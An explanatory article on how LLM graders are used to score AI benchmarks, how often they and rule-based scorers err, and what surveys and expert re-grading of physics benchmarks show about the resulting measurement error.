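# LLM graders in AI benchmarks: how widely they are used, how they fail and how to check them

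## What an LLM grader does and when its scores can be trusted

A benchmark for AI systems is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. For multiple-choice questions, a program only has to compare the chosen letter with the correct one. Many newer benchmarks ask for free text, such as a short factual answer, medical advice, a long report or working software. Good and bad answers of this kind can rarely be distinguished by comparing characters, so developers use a second language model to score them. This LLM grader, also called a judge, autograder or autorater, reads the output of the system under test and returns a verdict. A script then turns the verdicts into the benchmark score.

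The score therefore depends on two models, and the grader makes mistakes too. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) argued in *Judge Reliability Harness*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, that developers rarely test their graders systematically or report such tests with their results, and that the field needs more tools for testing them. Whether the field needs these tools depends on what goes wrong in grading and how much of that a careful person can find without them.

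### From an answer to a score

SimpleQA is an OpenAI benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) gives as an example the question of which Dutch player scored an open-play goal against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup. The reference answer, which is the correct answer given to the grader for comparison, is "Wout Weghorst". If a model replies that Wout Weghorst scored in the 83rd minute and again in stoppage time, a program that requires an exact match fails this correct reply because of the extra words. A looser program that accepts any reply containing the name wrongly passes "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst".

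SimpleQA's script instead pastes the question, the reference answer and the reply into a prompt for the grader. The prompt defines three verdicts (correct, incorrect, not attempted), gives examples of each and adds rules for awkward cases, such as accepting a misspelt name. The grader returns a single letter for its verdict. The script then calculates the score as the share of all questions graded "correct", which was 38.2% for GPT-4o in the original paper.

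A grader configuration consists of the grading model and its version, the prompt, the rubric (the written criteria for awarding points or a pass) and the sampling settings. Changing any of these can change the score, and benchmarks that reuse one of them can also copy its small flaws. SimpleQA's prompt requires numbers to be correct to the last significant figure, but a few lines later it lists "1.75" as a correct answer where the reference is "1.73 m". *LiveNewsBench* (2026), a benchmark for web search, reuses the prompt, including that example.

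Exact matching can give nearly the same results as an LLM grader. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) compared a strict matching program with two LLM graders on 1,770 outcomes, and each grader agreed with the program on about 96% of them. Most of the disagreements came from replies that the program could not parse, for instance because the answer line was in bold type. Most of the rest came from correct answers in another form or with extra words. An LLM grader is worth using when developers cannot control the form of the answer.

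### Four forms of grading

SimpleQA's method of matching answers against a reference suits questions with one right answer. Where many different answers can be good, developers write a rubric. For HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations, physicians wrote criteria worth between −10 and 10 points each. The grader prompt, reproduced in *MEDIC* (2024), includes an example criterion that the reply should mention side effects of oral iron "such as nausea, vomiting, and constipation". Under the prompt's rules, a reply that mentions only cramps still meets this criterion, because the side effects listed after "such as" are only examples.

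The grader decides whether the reply meets each criterion. The script then adds up the points for all met criteria, including negative ones, and divides by the highest total a reply could reach (*Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection*, 2026). A reply that meets a criterion worth 5 points, misses one worth 3 and commits a fault worth −4 scores (5 − 4) / 8, or 12.5%. Grading 3,474 of Google's AI Overviews with these rubrics took 41,180 separate requests to the grader in *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026).

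In pairwise grading, the grader receives two answers to the same task and picks the better one or declares a tie. GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work in 44 occupations, compares a model's slide deck or spreadsheet with one that a professional made for the same request. The score is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties. Pairwise grading doesn't require anyone to write a reference answer, but the result is only relative, so a bad answer can still win against a worse one.

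The fourth form is judging the record of an agent, a model that works through a task in many steps with tools. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) asks agents to replicate published machine-learning research from scratch. Its grader examines the agent's code, the log of its run and the files it produced, and checks points such as whether the code for a particular experiment actually ran. The benchmark has 8,316 of these pass-or-fail points across 20 papers, and combines them into a score with a weighted average. The forms overlap, since *PaperBench* also uses a rubric to define success.

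People can grade all of this, but it is slow and expensive. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) reported that its industry experts needed over an hour for each comparison. With 220 tasks and nine comparisons per task, testing each model would take roughly 2,000 expert hours, or somewhat less if experts ranked several pieces of work in one sitting. Specialists cost even more, and *Metric Match* (2026) cites a rate of up to $500 an hour for oncologists. For PaperBench, Starace and colleagues put human grading at tens of hours per paper and their LLM grader at about $66 per attempt. LLM grading can cost far less than that. In *DRBench Pro* (2026), grading 2,304 long research reports cost $629, or 27 cents each.

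OpenAI also trained an LLM grader for GDPval. It agreed with the experts in 66% of cases, while the experts agreed with each other in 71%. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommended expert comparison.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how consistently a grader gives the same score when nothing relevant has changed, and validity is how well its scores measure what the benchmark is claimed to measure. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) takes this distinction from measurement theory in the social sciences, where poor reliability means random error and poor validity means systematic error. Averaging over repeated runs reduces random error but not systematic error.

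A grader can be perfectly repeatable and still be no more accurate than a coin flip. A pairwise grader that always picks the first answer will return the same verdicts on every run, but if the first answer is better in only five of ten pairs, it will get only five right. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) found milder versions of this problem in real models. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash had test–retest reliability of at least 0.95 (1 is perfect), yet their split of wins between the two positions was 19 and 12.5 percentage points away from even, respectively.

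Scores on a scale can also be consistent but wrong. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had LLaMA-3-8B score 300 answers from 0 to 100, three times each. It gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers. But its scores had a correlation of only 0.275 with the average of nine human raters, and they were 23 points too high on average. Disagreement among the humans cannot explain this, because their scores correlated at 0.967, which is unusually high for human raters. LLaMA-3-8B is a small, old model, so the result is no guide to how good current graders are.

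Sometimes the fault is in the code that reads the grader's output. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), the script searched that output for the word CORRECT. INCORRECT contains that word, so the script counted every failed answer as a pass and gave a very small model a score of 100% on a trivia test. Rerunning the test would have produced the same score. The researchers noticed the error only because they had read some of the wrong answers themselves.

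Using several graders does not guarantee reliable scores either. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) compared four LLM graders with clinicians on 50 answers. All four were more lenient than the stricter clinician, and their pooled verdicts were no closer to the clinicians' than those of the best single grader. Scores can also be wrong because of what the grader is asked to flag. The study in *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) was meant to count false claims by AI agents working in a team, but its grader had to flag any statement incompatible with the facts. An agent that reported a teammate's error was therefore counted as hallucinating. A stronger grader would not have fixed this, and three capable models reproduced the mistake when the researchers scored their labels in the original way.

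A grader must also respond to changes in substance, as well as ignore irrelevant ones. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven graders on texts edited either in style alone or in substance. The graders scored 0.945 for holding steady under the stylistic edits, where a grader that never changes its verdict would score perfectly, but only 0.319 for responding to the substantive ones.

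### Sensitivity and specificity

For pass-or-fail grading, two numbers describe the errors. Suppose people have carefully checked 100 answers from one system and found 60 correct and 40 wrong, and an LLM grader has scored the same answers:

| | Grader passes | Grader fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly correct | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Truly wrong | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| Total | 66 | 34 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of correct answers that the grader passes, and specificity is the share of wrong answers that it fails. Suppose a grader passes 54 of 60 correct answers and fails 28 of 40 wrong ones. Its sensitivity is 90% and its specificity is 70%, the same rates as in an illustration in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025). The benchmark would report 66% for a system whose true score is 60%, because the grader passes 12 wrong answers along with the 54 correct ones.

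The size and even the direction of the error depend on the system under test. With the same two rates, a weak system that answers 20 out of 100 questions correctly gets passes for 18 correct answers and 24 wrong ones, so it scores 42%. A strong system with 90 correct answers scores 84%. The measured gap between them is 42 points, although the true gap is 70. This calculation assumes that the grader errs at the same rates on both systems, which may not be true.

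A single agreement figure does not show any of this. The grader in the table agrees with the humans on 82 answers out of 100. A useless grader that passes everything would agree with them on 90 out of 100 answers from the strong system, even though its specificity would be zero. Many researchers therefore prefer measures such as Cohen's kappa, which subtract the agreement expected by chance.

Checks often cover a grader's failures better than its passes, or the reverse. Wei and colleagues had a person answer 1,000 SimpleQA questions, and the grader failed 56 of the answers. They read those 56 and found that 15 were right, so more than a quarter of the failures were the grader's mistakes. Another 28 exposed faults in the question or the reference answer. They did not review the 944 passes in the same way, and their estimate of the benchmark's error rate assumes that the grader passed no wrong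 answer. In their only other check, an informal one, they read 300 graded answers, 100 for each verdict, and disagreed with two of the grades.

### The 2023 MT-Bench study

Much of the early confidence in LLM graders comes from a 2023 paper by Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They wrote 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, including writing and maths, and collected answers from six models ranging from LLaMA-13B to GPT-4. Then 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared pairs of answers and cast about 3,000 votes. GPT-4 also compared pairs, judging each one twice with the order swapped, and an answer won only if GPT-4 picked it both times.

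With ties excluded, GPT-4 agreed with a human voter in 85% of cases on the first turn, and two human voters agreed with each other in 81%. The abstract reported this as over 80% agreement, the same level as between humans. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%, where random voting would give 33%. Excluding ties had removed about a third of the comparisons between GPT-4 and humans. The choice of models also raised agreement, which was 70% for evenly matched models and nearly 100% for lopsided pairs. A benchmark that has to separate today's leading models consists largely of comparisons between evenly matched ones.

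GPT-4's lead over the humans comes partly from how agreement is calculated, as the study's appendix explains. If three people vote A, A and B, only one of the three pairs agrees, but a grader that votes A agrees with two of the three people. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found the same effect in the grading of code summaries. On contested items, GPT-4-turbo seemed to match the human consensus better than the humans matched each other, but a human rater put in the grader's place showed a lead of similar size.

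The human votes were a weak standard for comparison in any case. When *Rating Roulette* (2025) re-analysed them, raw agreement between humans was 0.827, but Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance, was 0.478, well under the customary threshold of 0.8. Zheng and colleagues had also shown voters GPT-4's reasoning whenever they disagreed with it, and in 34% of those cases the voters were willing to change their vote. Zheng and colleagues took this as a sign that GPT-4 can improve human judgment. It could equally mean that fluent explanations sway people, and a vote changed after reading the grader's reasoning is no longer an independent check on the grader.

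Above all, the study measured preference. Zheng and colleagues acknowledged that they had largely neglected safety and had combined accuracy, relevance and creativity into one verdict. In a small side test on ten maths questions, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 gradings with the default prompt, and in 3 of 20 when given a reference answer. Later models differ more in how well they recognise correct answers than their MT-Bench figures suggest. Norman and colleagues ran 21 graders on MT-Bench, and all of them agreed with the human votes between 79% and 85% of the time. On JudgeBench, where the labels record which answer is objectively correct, the same graders ranged from 65% to 96%. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 3.1 Pro were less than one point apart on MT-Bench and 30 points apart on JudgeBench.

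## How many benchmarks now depend on LLM graders

One large review found that 17% of papers introducing a benchmark between 2018 and 2024 used LLM graders. Another large review put the share at 46% for papers on text generation in 2025. Neither review covers 2026, but readers can often look up what graded a particular score. In the current version of one well-known index, components with 60% of the weight use an LLM grader for some or all of their scoring.

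### Benchmark papers, 2018 to 2024

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 papers that introduced a benchmark for language models or substantially changed an existing one. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language technology. A keyword search of titles and abstracts left 2,189. GPT-4o mini screened these down to 522, and 29 expert reviewers read those and kept 445. The reviewers recorded how each benchmark scored its answers, and many benchmarks used more than one method:

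| Scoring method | Used at least partly | Used exclusively |
|---|---|---|
| Exact matching | 81.3% | 40.7% |
| Soft matching, with partial credit | 20.9% | 0.9% |
| LLM grader | 17.1% | 3.1% |
| Human ratings | 13.0% | 1.8% |

About 76 of the 445 benchmarks used an LLM grader, and about 14 used only LLM grading. About 206 benchmarks (46.4%) asked for free-text responses in at least some of their tasks, so at least 130 of them scored those responses without an LLM grader.

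The 17.1% is an average over seven years, but it mostly reflects the last few because the number of benchmark papers grew every year. It is also approximate, since two reviewers who independently coded 46 of the papers had an average chance-corrected agreement of only 0.52 across all questions.

### Text-generation papers, 2020 to 2025

*What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) examines how researchers evaluate generated text. It covers 3,334 papers, selected from 14,171 at four language-technology conferences, on the 30 most common text-generation tasks, such as dialogue, translation and summarisation. Fewer than 1% of the papers published before 2023 used an LLM grader, compared with 46% of those published in 2025. Over the whole period, the share using human evaluation fell from 51% to 43%, while the share using automatic metrics, such as counts of words shared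 with a reference text, stayed at around 95%.

The 46% is a share of papers, most of which test a new method rather than introduce a benchmark. Yang and colleagues also left out 15 kinds of task, including code generation, mathematics and multiple-choice questions, mainly because programs can check the answers. LLM graders are most useful for the remaining tasks, but their use still varies a lot from task to task. Translation researchers hardly used LLM graders until 2025, while 137 of 462 question-answering papers from the six years used them.

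Pooling the years hides most of the growth. From 2020 to 2025 as a whole, only 679 of the 3,334 papers (20%) used an LLM grader. Bean and colleagues found a similar share among benchmark papers, 17.1%, which may hide a similar rise.

Language models did most of the counting for this review. Three open models (DeepSeek-R1, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-235B) read each paper and answered four yes-or-no questions, including whether the paper used an LLM to assess outputs. Another model then checked the majority answer against the full text. Eleven researchers coded 110 of the papers by hand. On the question about LLM graders, the models' final answer matched the human one in 95% of cases, while two people working independently agreed in 89%.

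Nearly all of the models' errors were false positives. They missed none of the papers that used an LLM grader, but 16% of the papers they flagged as using one did not. For human evaluation, 25% of the flagged papers were false positives. Many of these errors came from papers that were not about text generation, and the later selection of tasks removed some of them. Both 2025 figures are therefore probably somewhat too high, but correcting them at these rates would still leave LLM graders more common than human evaluation.

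Neither review shows how many benchmarks use LLM graders in 2026. Bean and colleagues cover papers only through 2024, and Yang and colleagues cover papers through 2025 but count a different kind of paper. Both reviews include only academic conferences, so they miss benchmarks that companies publish on their own. A current count would require checking the scoring code of benchmarks in use, for example those in a public collection such as Inspect Evals.

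### How many papers check their grader

Yang and colleagues report that 16% of the 2025 papers in their review compared an LLM grader with human judgments. The figure of fewer than 8% in their abstract covers all six years of the review, in which 254 of 3,334 papers (7.6%) reported such a comparison. The share is higher for 2025 because far more papers had an LLM grader to check that year.

Both percentages include papers that used no LLM grader, which makes the gap look larger than it is. Of the 679 papers that did use one, 254 (37.4%) reported checking it against people. For 2025, the share was about 35% (16% divided by 46%), so it has not improved as use has grown.

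Of the other 425 papers, 246 had no human evaluation, so the researchers would have had to collect human labels first. The remaining 179 had both human and LLM scores but did not report a comparison. In 76% of these 179 papers, people and the grader had scored at least one quality in common, such as relevance. Those researchers could probably have run the check with data they already had, without new software such as the Judge Reliability Harness.

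These figures also come from a model's reading of the papers. Nine researchers checked 90 of the papers and agreed with the model on 89% of them about whether a comparison was present. The model was much worse at extracting results. It found about 4 values per paper where people found about 14, mainly because converting the PDFs to text had destroyed the tables. Yang and colleagues therefore relied on 70 papers that people had read for the results.

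In those 70 papers, LLM graders agreed moderately well with people on overall quality but much less on specific qualities. For fluency and coherence, the median correlation with human scores was around 0.4 or lower, and results varied widely between papers. Agreement was also poor on how useful a text was for its task. A grader that passes a check on overall quality may still be unfit to score the specific qualities that a benchmark reports.

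The low correlations don't necessarily mean the graders made large errors. Most current models write fluently, and when nearly all outputs are good, small disagreements can lower the correlation. The 70 papers also used many different graders, tasks and statistics, so 0.4 is not an estimate for any particular grader today.

### The decline of human evaluation

A second review confirms that the share of papers with human evaluation has fallen. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, used three language models to select papers on long-form text generation from five conferences. Adding up their counts by year gives the following:

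| Year | Papers on long-form generation | With human evaluation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 731 | 446 | 61% |
| 2024 | 871 | 573 | 66% |
| 2025 | 2,018 | 872 | 43% |

The number of papers with human evaluation nearly doubled in two years, but their share fell because the number of papers on long-form generation grew even faster. The counts are approximate, since people read 356 of the selected papers and found that 72 did not belong.

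The evidence is mixed on whether researchers are replacing human evaluators with LLM graders. In data from Yang and colleagues, papers that used an LLM grader were 1.28 times as likely to include human evaluation as papers that did not, after adjustment for year, task and conference. But papers from 2025 were 0.86 times as likely to include it as papers from 2020, although the confidence interval reaches 1.00, which would mean no change. In question answering, human evaluation dropped sharply as LLM graders spread, which looks like replacement.

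Some of these studies also use human scores as the standard for testing the LLM grader. Mei and colleagues describe this use as growing. At the EMNLP conference, however, the share of papers in which people and an LLM grader scored the same qualities rose from 4% in 2023 to 30% in 2024, then fell to 12% in 2025.

The quality of the human scores is often hard to judge as well. Mei and colleagues read 284 papers in full and looked for 20 details that another researcher would need to repeat the human evaluation. Half of the papers gave seven or fewer. Only 46% reported how well the human raters agreed with each other, and none calculated how many samples they needed. When the quality of the human scores is unknown, a grader's agreement with them is weak evidence that the grader is accurate.

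### Low-resource languages and safety

Checks on LLM graders are scarcest for low-resource languages, which have little data for training and testing models. Qualified human raters are also hardest to find for these languages, which makes LLM graders especially tempting. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) started from 650 papers that mention LLM graders in the main archive of language-technology research and found only 33 that used one in a multilingual or low-resource setting.

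Of these 33 papers, 23 compared the grader with human or reference labels in at least one language, two tested only whether it was consistent, and eight did not test it at all. Not all of the 23 tested every language they graded. Mendonca and colleagues, for instance, built a grader for dialogues in English, French, German, Italian and Chinese, but compared it with human ratings only in English. Three of the eight papers without any test graded text in low-resource languages. In one of these three, Duwal and colleagues used GPT-4o as the sole grader of Nepali text and justified this by citing earlier work on the model's language coverage.

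An LLM grader that works well in English may not work well in other languages. The survey cites Fu and Liu, who measured how consistent LLM graders were across 25 languages. Average agreement, corrected for chance, was about 0.3, and it was lowest in low-resource languages. Neither larger models nor multilingual training directly improved it. The survey also cites Hada and colleagues, who found that GPT-4 tended to give high scores where human opinions differed, most strongly in lower-resource languages and those with non-Latin scripts. A benchmark whose grader has this bias would make models look better in these languages than they are.

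Safety evaluation also often lacks human checks. Yang and colleagues found that harmful content was among the ten qualities LLM graders scored most often, but not among the ten that human raters scored most often. They found 47 dialogue papers in which an LLM, usually GPT-4 or GPT-4o, graded safety, and noted that human evaluation of dialogue rarely covers it. They recommend keeping human raters, especially for safety. Of the 33 multilingual papers, four graded safety or toxicity, and three of these did not test the grader.

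Part of the difficulty is that people disagree about what counts as harmless. Bean and colleagues found that alignment benchmarks, which made up 8.1% of their sample, often measured things with contested definitions. In those cases, a grader can apply its rubric perfectly and still produce a score that many readers would reject.

### Looking up what graded a score

For a particular score, the grader configuration matters more than the overall number of benchmarks that use LLM graders, but the benchmark's name is often not enough to identify that configuration. Surge AI created GDP.pdf, a benchmark of questions about long professional documents, and grades it with Gemini 3.5 Flash. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, grades the same tasks with GPT-5.6 Luna. It also feeds the documents to the models differently, and it warns that the two sets of scores are not directly comparable.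 Readers therefore need to find out who ran the test and then look for that organisation's description of the scoring.

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists these details for the company's Intelligence Index, a weighted average of nine benchmarks. The table shows version 5.0.1, current since November 2026.

| Component | Task | Weight | Scored by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase v1.1 | Business projects with many files | 15% | LLM graders from three companies |
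| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Factual questions | 15% | LLM grader (GPT-5.6 Luna) |
| HLE-Diamond | Very hard academic questions | 10% | LLM grader (GPT-5.6 Luna) |
| GDP.pdf | Questions about long documents | 5% | LLM grader (GPT-5.6 Luna) |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to open-source software | 15% | Software tests and LLM grader (GPT-6 Luna) |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Scientific work in a terminal | 15% | Software tests |
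| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Technical work in a terminal | 10% | Software tests |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | Research-level physics problems | 10% | Grading server run by the benchmark's authors |
| AutomationBench-AA | Office workflows across several apps | 5% | Program that checks the final state of the apps |

LLM graders alone score components worth 45% of the index. FrontierCode, worth 15%, combines an LLM grader with tests. Programs score the remaining 40%, assuming that CritPt's grading server doesn't use a language model. This is plausible because the answers are numbers, formulas and short programs, but Artificial Analysis does not say so explicitly.

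The share can also go down. In version 4.3, from September 2026, LLM graders alone scored components worth 65% of the index. A month later, version 5.0 removed three of those components, halved the weight of GDP.pdf and added coding and science tests that programs score wholly or partly.

The table also shows that a single model, GPT-5.6 Luna, grades three components that together make up 30% of the index. It has had this role since the graders were upgraded in August 2026. Artificial Analysis says it chose this model for matching answers after comparing it with human judgment on two benchmarks, an older version of HLE and a test of long documents that is no longer in the index. It gives no agreement rate there. The comparison did not include AA-Omniscience, where the grader chooses between four verdicts, or GDP.pdf, where it applies a rubric, and these two account for 20% of the index.

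A label such as "panel of judges" can mean that several models grade each item or that they divide the items between them. AA-Briefcase uses models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, partly to limit any bias towards a grader's own family, but only one of them grades each criterion or comparison. On Harvey LAB-AA, a legal benchmark outside the index, three models grade every criterion, and the score averages their verdicts.

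Other benchmarks split the grading between an LLM and a program. In ITBench-AA, which asks for the causes of computer failures, the LLM only matches the names in an answer to those in the reference answer, and a program calculates the score. In AA-AnalystAgent, a test of data analysis, a program can overrule the LLM grader if the submitted number clearly matches the reference. The program can only turn a fail into a pass, so it doesn't catch wrong answers that the grader accepts. Labelling benchmarks only as "using an LLM grader" would group these two with AA-Omniscience, although the LLM has much less influence on their scores.

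### What heavy use implies about error

The share of scores that depend on LLM graders does not by itself show how many of those scores are wrong. It counts matching a short answer to a reference the same as judging a business report, which is much harder. Scores from programs can also be wrong. Until September 2026, SciCode, a test of scientific programming that was then part of the index, had a time limit of 60 seconds, and the scoring program failed correct code that ran too slowly. Artificial Analysis raised the limit to 300 seconds and regraded the results. In the same month it also corrected 16 reference answers in a benchmark of 100 questions. Even a perfect grader would have marked responses against those 16 wrong answers.

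The more of an index one grader scores, the more its errors can affect the results. Suppose GPT-5.6 Luna overscores one company's models by 3 points on every component it grades. Because those components carry 30% of the weight, the models' index scores would rise by 0.9 points. If it overscored all models equally, every score would be too high but the ranking would stay the same. When comparing models, it therefore matters most whether the grader's errors differ from one model to another.

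A benchmark's scoring rule can magnify small grader errors. GDP.pdf has about 13 criteria per task, and an answer passes only if the grader accepts it on every one. If the grader wrongly rejected a criterion 2% of the time, and these errors were independent, it would fail about 23% of perfect answers (1 − 0.98^13).

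## Choosing between a fixed rule and a model as the grader

A benchmark can avoid an LLM grader's errors by asking only questions that a program can mark. A program costs almost nothing to run, gives the same verdict every time and isn't affected by how persuasive an answer sounds. *LiveBench* (2024) supports this approach with a test in which GPT-4 Turbo graded competition maths and logic puzzles and made far too many errors to be usable. But the paper makes an exception for graders that are given the correct answer, as SimpleQA's grader is. Relying on programs also limits which questions a benchmark can ask, and programs make marking errors too.

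### Multiple-choice questions

Multiple-choice questions are easy to mark, but they test whether a model can recognise an answer rather than produce one. Chandak, Goel and colleagues trained a small model to pick the correct option without seeing the question (*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, 2025). It was right 41% of the time on MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test with ten options per question, compared with 10% for guessing. Other models may not use clues in the options when they can see the question, but a correct choice is still weak evidence that a model could have given the answer without seeing the options.

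Chandak and colleagues then removed the options and compared ways of marking the free answers. On MATH, a set of competition problems, they used an established maths-checking program as the standard. When given the reference answer, an LLM grader with only 1.7 billion parameters agreed with the program almost perfectly (0.97 on Scott's pi, which corrects for chance agreement). DeepSeek-V3, which is about 400 times larger, scored 0.98 with the reference answer but only 0.72 without it. Agreement was 0.26 for multiple-choice results on the same problems, mainly because the tested model picked the right option for problems it could not solve without options.

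Human graders marked free-form answers to multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, with the options removed. Recent LLM graders that were given the reference answer agreed with the human graders about as well as the human graders agreed with each other. Removing the options changed the ranking of several models. It did not raise costs, because models write longer responses when they have options to consider.

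These results apply only to questions that have a single correct answer and make sense without the options. Keeping only such questions removed more than half of the two datasets and shifted the rest towards science and maths. Chandak and colleagues did not test whether a model could fool the grader, such as by giving several answers at once.

### How a rule marks a free answer

A program can also mark short free-form answers. Suppose a response ends "so the probability is 1/2" and the reference answer is 0.5. The program extracts "1/2", converts both answers to the same form and compares them, and each of these steps can fail.

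Extraction fails when the answer is in a format the program does not recognize. The official program for ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, accepts only the form "The answer is X." Llama-3.2-11B usually put the letter of its answer in brackets. *Same Outputs, Different Scores* (Hasan and Lwowski, 2026) found that accepting both forms raised the model's score from 44.8% to 74.3% on the same responses.

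The program can also extract the wrong text. Reasoning models often repeat the options before choosing one. MMAD, a benchmark about defects in industrial products, has 13 scoring scripts. Eleven use the last option letter in a response, and two use the first. One reasoning model scored 78.4% when the last letter was used and 68.9% when the first was used. Every response contained a readable letter, so following the format did not prevent the error.

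Normalisation has to cover every way of writing the same answer. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, show a program marking "45°" wrong because the reference answer is π/4. In *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025), a program rejected a correct list of four number pairs because the model had put each pair in its own box. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) warns that normalisation can also damage the reference answer, because parsing may change the expression. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) marks maths answers by rule and acknowledges that the rule misses some equivalent forms.

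The comparison itself can be too strict or too loose. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) audited a program that marked answers to 41 questions about financial documents. The program passed a text answer if it contained the reference answer or a listed alternative. It therefore failed "$8.4M" when the reference was "$8.4 million", as well as dates and company names written differently from the reference. Allowing for such variants changed 46 of nearly 1,500 answers from fails to passes.

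*SEC-bench Pro* (2026) shows the trade-off in a software security task where an AI agent has to trigger a known flaw. Under a rule that counts any crash, GPT-5.5 had 116 successes on Linux, but only 106 involved the right flaw. A stricter rule, which also requires the repaired version of the software to run and exit cleanly, rejected valid results when that version stopped for an unrelated reason.

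Huang and colleagues measured how often programs that grade maths answers make these errors. They tested three programs on a strong open model's answers to problems from four datasets. About 99% or more of the answers that the programs accepted were correct. But the simplest program, which mostly compares strings, marked 14% of correct answers wrong on average, and the other two marked 7% to 8% wrong. On a dataset that includes physics and finance, the three programs rejected between 42% and 65% of correct answers. They also rejected more correct answers from stronger models, which makes the gap between strong and weak models look smaller than it is. The study used an LLM grader, GPT-4o, to decide which answers were correct, and its decisions agreed closely with those of two people on a sample of 1,000 answers.

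### Physics benchmarks re-graded by experts

In September 2026, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, examined whether such errors explain the low scores of leading models on physics benchmarks. They used six benchmarks, keeping only text questions with a definite final answer. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro first received scores under the original conditions, as far as these were available. Physicists then reviewed questions in their own fields and sorted the failures into three categories:

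- **Model error:** the question and the reference answer are sound, and the model's answer is wrong.
- **Grader error:** the question and the reference answer are sound and the model's answer is right, but the grader fails it.
- **Benchmark error:** the question or the reference answer is itself faulty.

To save reviewers' time, the researchers ran GPT-5.6 Sol separately on four of the benchmarks and kept only the questions it failed. It had up to five attempts per question on PHYBench and HLE-Physics (the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam), and one attempt on the other two. The reviewers, mostly physics PhD students, saw the question, the reference answer, one response and an AI-written preliminary review.

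| Benchmark | Original grader | Questions | Failed | Benchmark errors | Grader errors | Model errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | Rule | 100 | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | Rule | 100 | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | Rule and LLM | 100 | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| HLE-Physics | LLM | 202 | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |

On the first three benchmarks, which draw on published exercises and exams, the reviewers attributed 148 of 152 failures to benchmark or grader errors and four to the model. Grader errors were the main cause of failure on the two benchmarks marked by rules alone. PHYBench's program gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6), even though it equals the reference answer, (√6/18)P. On the two benchmarks with an LLM grader, most failures came from faulty questions or reference answers. One PRISM-Physics question asked for an electron's time of flight without giving any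 distance or speed.

The finding that the model was rarely at fault is more certain than how the errors divide between the benchmark and the grader. Two reviewers looked at 196 of the 250 failures and disagreed on 56, which a third reviewer settled. In 34 of these disagreements, one reviewer blamed the benchmark and the other blamed the grader. In the other 22, one reviewer blamed the model.

For the remaining two benchmarks, experts reviewed questions the model had passed as well as those it had failed, and repaired faulty ones where they could. They found faults in 30 of the 50 questions in CMT-Benchmark, which covers condensed matter theory, and dropped one. They reviewed 56 of the 70 research-level challenges in CritPt, found faults in 21 and dropped two. CritPt's official answers are not public, so the experts worked out their own.

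The researchers then retested the models on the corrected questions, using the same LLM grader and reference answers throughout. The table shows average accuracy over four attempts, except for the original CritPt scores, which are five-attempt averages from Artificial Analysis.

| Benchmark | Questions kept | GPT-5.6 Sol | Fable 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 87 of 100 | 26.5% → 90.2% | 39.5% → 87.6% | 46.5% → 89.9% |
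| PRISM-Physics | 74 of 100 | 13.0% → 94.6% | 7.5% → 84.8% | 11.3% → 87.8% |
| UGPhysics | 82 of 100 | 83.0% → 92.1% | 78.3% → 87.8% | 86.5% → 90.9% |
| HLE-Physics | 116 of 202 | 47.3% → 78.7% | 47.0% → 75.7% | 41.0% → 64.9% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 49 of 50 | 61.0% → 87.2% | 53.5% → 85.2% | 50.5% → 78.1% |
| CritPt | 54 of 70 | 32.3% → 87.5% | 28.6% → 78.2% | 17.7% → 54.6% |

On PHYBench, GPT-5.6 Sol moved from last of the three models to first. The researchers dropped faulty questions only if GPT-5.6 Sol had failed them, which may have helped it slightly.

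### How much of the gain came from better grading

The corrected scores reflect changes to both the questions and the grading. The counts of failures allow a rough separation. In the run used to select cases, PHYBench's program passed answers to 44 of 100 questions. Dropping the 13 faulty questions raises this to 44 of 87, or 51%. Correcting the 40 grader errors as well gives 84 of 87, or 97%. The same calculation for the other benchmarks gives:

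| Benchmark | Passed originally | After dropping faulty questions | After also correcting the grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 44% | 51% | 97% |
| PRISM-Physics | 26% | 35% | 100% |
| UGPhysics | 78% | 95% | 99% |
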